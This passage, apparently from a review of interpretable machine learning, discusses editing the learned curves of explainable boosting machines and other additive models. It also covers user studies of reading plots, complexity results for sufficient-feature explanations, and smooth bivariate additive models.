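The earthquake model of Hsiao and colleagues is a recent example of such a repair. It has five features, and so five curves and ten pair surfaces. The researchers edited the terms for three features whose physical effects they understood: groundwater depth, the strength of the shaking and the distance to the nearest river. For groundwater and shaking, they fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to the parts of each original curve that made physical sense, then replaced the whole original with it. For distance, they drew a single step, because a riverbank makes spreading more likely only at sites close to it.

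To correct a pair surface, they added the two new curves and rescaled the sum to the range of the old surface. They then replaced only the cells where the old and new values differed by more than 40% of that range. In the surface for groundwater and shaking, this changed about 12% of the 900 cells.

| Result on test sites | Original EBM | Edited EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
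| False positives, as a share of all sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| False negatives, as a share of all sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |

The edits corrected 56 wrong predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong. One of those 109 was for a site 90 metres from a river, where the shaking was strong but the ground did not spread. In the original model, the surface for distance and shaking contributed −3.7 to the score, which is physically implausible but led to the right answer. In the edited model, it contributed +3.2. That change alone multiplied the predicted odds of spreading by about 1,000.

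Hsiao and colleagues suspect that soil type, which the model doesn't include, explains such sites. The original model used the available features as a substitute for soil type. The edit removed that substitute but could not supply the missing soil information.

The test sites come from the same earthquake as the training data, so the original model could benefit from the same substitutes there. The edited model's lower accuracy therefore doesn't show that it would do worse in another earthquake, but there is no direct evidence that it would do better either. Only data from other earthquakes could settle this.

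The edited pair surfaces are also harder to interpret than they look. The sum of two single-feature curves contains no interaction, so copying parts of it into a pair surface adds main effects to that surface. A reader would have to purify the edited model before treating its curves as complete main effects.

The black boxes in the study, a random forest and an XGBoost model, had a similar flaw. Their Shapley values showed that strong shaking often lowered the predicted risk. XGBoost was the most accurate model, at 0.84, but it had no separate curve for shaking that an expert could redraw.

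Editing can also compensate for imperfect labels. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes an EBM that finds overshooting tops, the domes of cloud that strong updrafts push above a thunderstorm. The researchers had no labels for these domes, so they trained the model on radar labels for convection in general. After examining its results on images from a different year, they edited the functions it had learned. Because they meant the edits to move the model away from its labels, accuracy on those labels can't show whether the edits helped.

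*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for wind farms. The analyst trains a full EBM, then removes or adds terms on an expert's advice, even if accuracy falls. *ParamBoost* (2026) instead builds the expert's knowledge into training, for example by requiring a curve to rise throughout. The other curves can then adjust to the constraint, whereas an edit after training leaves them unchanged.

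### Edits when features are correlated

Editing one curve and leaving the others unchanged can defeat the purpose of the edit. Suppose a misleading pattern lowers the recorded risk by 1 for each unit of x₁. A second feature, x₂, has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1. Because of concurvity, the trained model may divide the pattern equally between the two curves.

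| Model | Slope of x₁ | Slope of x₂ | Average change in score per unit of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.95 |
| After deleting the curve for x₁ | 0 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| After removing x₁ from the data and retraining | – | −0.9 | −0.81 |

Deleting the curve for x₁ removes only about half of the pattern, because the curve for x₂ contains the rest. Dropping x₁ and retraining removes even less, because the new model uses x₂ as a substitute. If the original model had assigned the whole pattern to x₁, deleting its curve would have removed the pattern completely.

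An analyst should therefore keep a suspicious feature during training, so that its curve captures as much of the pattern as possible, and then edit the curve. The analyst also has to inspect the curves of correlated features and every pair surface that includes them. In the pneumonia model, chronic lung disease may well overlap with asthma, so correcting only the asthma term might not be enough.

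An expert who edits a curve also has to decide where the new one should go. Setting the asthma term to zero gives asthmatic patients the same predicted risk as otherwise identical patients without asthma, although their risk without intensive care is higher. The hospital records can't show how much higher, because these patients usually received that care, so the expert has to choose a value or find other data.

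### What people could do with the curves

Experts can find and correct a fault only if they can read the plots. Tan and colleagues tested this with 50 people, who were either doctoral students in science and engineering or college-educated people who had taken a machine-learning course. Each person saw one explanation of the same neural network, which predicted bicycle rentals, and answered questions about it.

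In the first stage, 24 people saw either five additive curves or a decision tree of depth four. In the second, 14 people saw either two curves or a tree of depth two. The last 12 saw either a linear model with two features or a set of five rules. The paper gives only these totals, but nearly all of its percentages fit an even split at each stage, with 12, 7 and 6 people per group.

| Task | Five curves | Depth-four tree | Two curves | Depth-two tree |
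|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% |
| Ranked all five features correctly | 45% | 0% | – | – |
| Noticed the morning and afternoon peaks | 75% | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Computed a change in the prediction | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% | – | – |
| Average time in minutes | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 |

The clearest result in favour of the curves is that about nine of 12 people noticed the daily peaks in them, while nobody noticed the peaks in the deeper tree. The result is much weaker for the data error, in which the data showed low demand in spring and high demand in winter. It is probably four people against one, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

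The small tree was better for calculation. When asked how the prediction changes at 11 am if the temperature rises from 15 to 20 degrees, all seven people with the small tree answered correctly, compared with one of the seven with two curves. Someone using a tree follows two branches and compares the numbers at the ends, while someone using a curve has to estimate two heights from a plot. Software that prints the contributions would probably remove most of the curves' disadvantage. The linear model was also easy to calculate with, and 83% of its users answered correctly, but none of them noticed the daily peaks.

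Every explanation in this study was a simplified copy of a black box, so the study compares curves with trees and rules, not an additive model with an explained black box. People would presumably have read the curves equally well if the predictions had come from an additive model with those same curves. The questions also didn't test whether people could tell where an explanation differed from the network. For example, any additive copy gives temperature the same effect at 11 am as at midnight, but the network may not.

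### Explanations with a guarantee

Someone who reads every curve correctly may still not know which features settle a particular prediction. *No silver bullet* argues that people who inspect interpretable models by hand can produce correct explanations that include many unnecessary features. It recommends computing explanations that are correct and include no redundant features.

One such explanation is a sufficient set, a set of features that guarantees the predicted class however the other features vary. The smallest sufficient set is usually the most useful. For an additive model, we can find it by calculating how far each feature could lower the score. Suppose a model predicts the positive class whenever the score is at least 0. Its intercept is 0, and a case has these contributions:

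| Feature | Contribution now | Lowest possible contribution | Possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The score is 2.1. If features 2, 3 and 4 all vary, it can fall by at most 2.0, so fixing feature 1 alone guarantees the positive class. A search that lets feature 1 vary first would miss this, because feature 1 can lower the score by 1.8 and no other feature can then vary safely. The search would return features 2, 3 and 4, a set with no redundant features but three times as large as necessary.

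For general neural networks, the number of steps needed to find the smallest sufficient set can grow exponentially with the number of features. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses the additive structure to avoid this. Its algorithm runs a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output, to narrow down the lowest output of each feature's subnetwork until it can rank the features by how far each one's contribution could fall. A binary search through the ranking then finds how many features can vary without changing the prediction. In practice, the search usually allows each feature to vary only within a chosen distance of its current value.

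They also show that a plot based on sampled points can mislead. A feature's contribution can be positive at every sampled point but have a narrow dip between two of them, deep enough to change the predicted class. The steep exp-centred units in some neural additive models can create such dips.

The difficulty depends on the type of curve and the type of input. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves results for splines, neural additive models and EBMs. In the table, "easy" means that there is an algorithm whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, and "hard" means that no such algorithm exists under standard assumptions.

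| Inputs | Curves | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest set that can change the class | Whether a feature ever matters | Shapley values, numerical output | Shapley values, predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few listed values | any | easy | easy | hard | easy | hard |
| Many discrete values | splines | easy | easy | hard | easy | hard |
| Many discrete values | NAM or EBM | hard | hard | hard | hard | hard |
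| Continuous | splines | easy | easy | easy | easy | hard |
| Continuous | NAM or EBM | hard | hard | hard | hard | hard |

If a feature has only a few listed values, we can find the lowest point of its curve by trying each one. The lowest point of a spline is also easy to find, because its pieces are simple polynomials. A neural subnetwork is harder, because its number of straight pieces can multiply with each layer. The algorithm for neural additive models is efficient in the number of calls to the verifier, but each call can be slow in the worst case.

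The hardness result for EBMs doesn't seem to apply to ordinary finished models. Each curve in these models is a lookup table, so a program can find its lowest entry in one pass. Even before the software merges the trees into tables, a sum of trees that each split on a single feature changes only at those splits. The proof presumably assumes a more general kind of tree.

How easily we can calculate Shapley values for an additive model depends on which output we explain. For a numerical output and independent features, a feature's Shapley value is the height of its centred curve. For a predicted class, the model applies a threshold to the total score, so the effect of one feature depends on all the others. Explaining the log-odds avoids this problem, but the values then describe the score rather than the class.

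Interactions remove much of the advantage of additive models. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that finding the smallest sufficient set of features can be as hard for an additive model with interactions up to some fixed order as for a general neural network. The theorem doesn't specify that order, so it doesn't show that pairwise interactions alone make the task this hard.

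The difficulty arises because one feature can affect several terms in opposite directions. In an example from the paper, the score is the sum of two pair terms, and x₂ appears in both:

| Value of x₂ | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The other two features are fixed here and guarantee a positive score. But if we add the lowest value of each term, we get −2 − 2 = −4 and wrongly conclude that a positive score isn't guaranteed. The two minima need different values of x₂, so they can't occur together.

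Refaeli and colleagues suggest either keeping the terms sparse, so that few of them share features, or accepting the cautious calculation with separate minima. The sets found by that calculation are always sufficient but may be larger than necessary. On nine benchmarks, their explanations were still considerably smaller than those from standard algorithms, and their models were much more accurate than neural additive models without interactions.

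### Can people read dozens of irregular plots?

Rudin cites an estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, but the pneumonia model has 56 terms. Caruana and colleagues would show them as a scrollable list of plots sorted by importance, with a histogram beside each. A reader could then review every term, but the list doesn't help them combine the plots mentally.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that many GA2Ms are transparent only in name, because their curves and surfaces are too irregular to compare with expert knowledge. A bivariate additive model (BAM) is a GA2M made entirely of simple surfaces. Each one is a single smooth hill or valley:

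f(x₁, x₂) = a · exp(−½(u₁² + u₂²))

Here a is the height, which is negative for a valley. u₁ and u₂ are distances from the centre along the surface's two main directions, measured in widths. Along each direction, the width can differ on either side of the centre. Eight numbers therefore describe a surface: the height, two coordinates for the centre, a rotation angle and four widths. Training selects each pair of features, and a surface can also use just one feature.

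Koike compared a BAM of 15 surfaces with EBMs on six datasets. The first three rows give RMSE (lower is better), and the others give AUC (higher is better).

| Dataset | EBM, main effects only | BAM | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bicycle rentals | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Wine quality | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Titanic survival | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
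| Census income | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

The BAM did much better than the EBM without pairs on bicycle rentals, where interactions are strong, but slightly worse on four of the other five datasets. The EBM with pairs was more accurate on every dataset except the Titanic data, where the differences are well within the variation between test sets. It also required many more plots. With five pairs per feature, as in Koike's comparison, the EBM for bicycle rentals has 13 curves and 65 surfaces.

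Fewer and smoother plots should be easier to read, but Koike didn't test this with readers. Surfaces can also share features. In a three-surface model of Titanic survival, sex and passenger class each appear in two surfaces, so readers have to add up plots to see the effect of either one. The model doesn't separate main effects from interactions. Training is also sensitive to its starting point, so Koike trained each model ten times and kept the best result.

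Smoothness can also hide the jumps a reviewer is looking for. Caruana advises readers to watch for jumps at round numbers, which he says almost always come from human, social or policy effects. A jump can also come from the training algorithm, but a reviewer can investigate it only if the plot shows it. A BAM would tend to smooth the jump at a treatment threshold into a gradual slope, which might look more plausible to a doctor than the pattern in the records.
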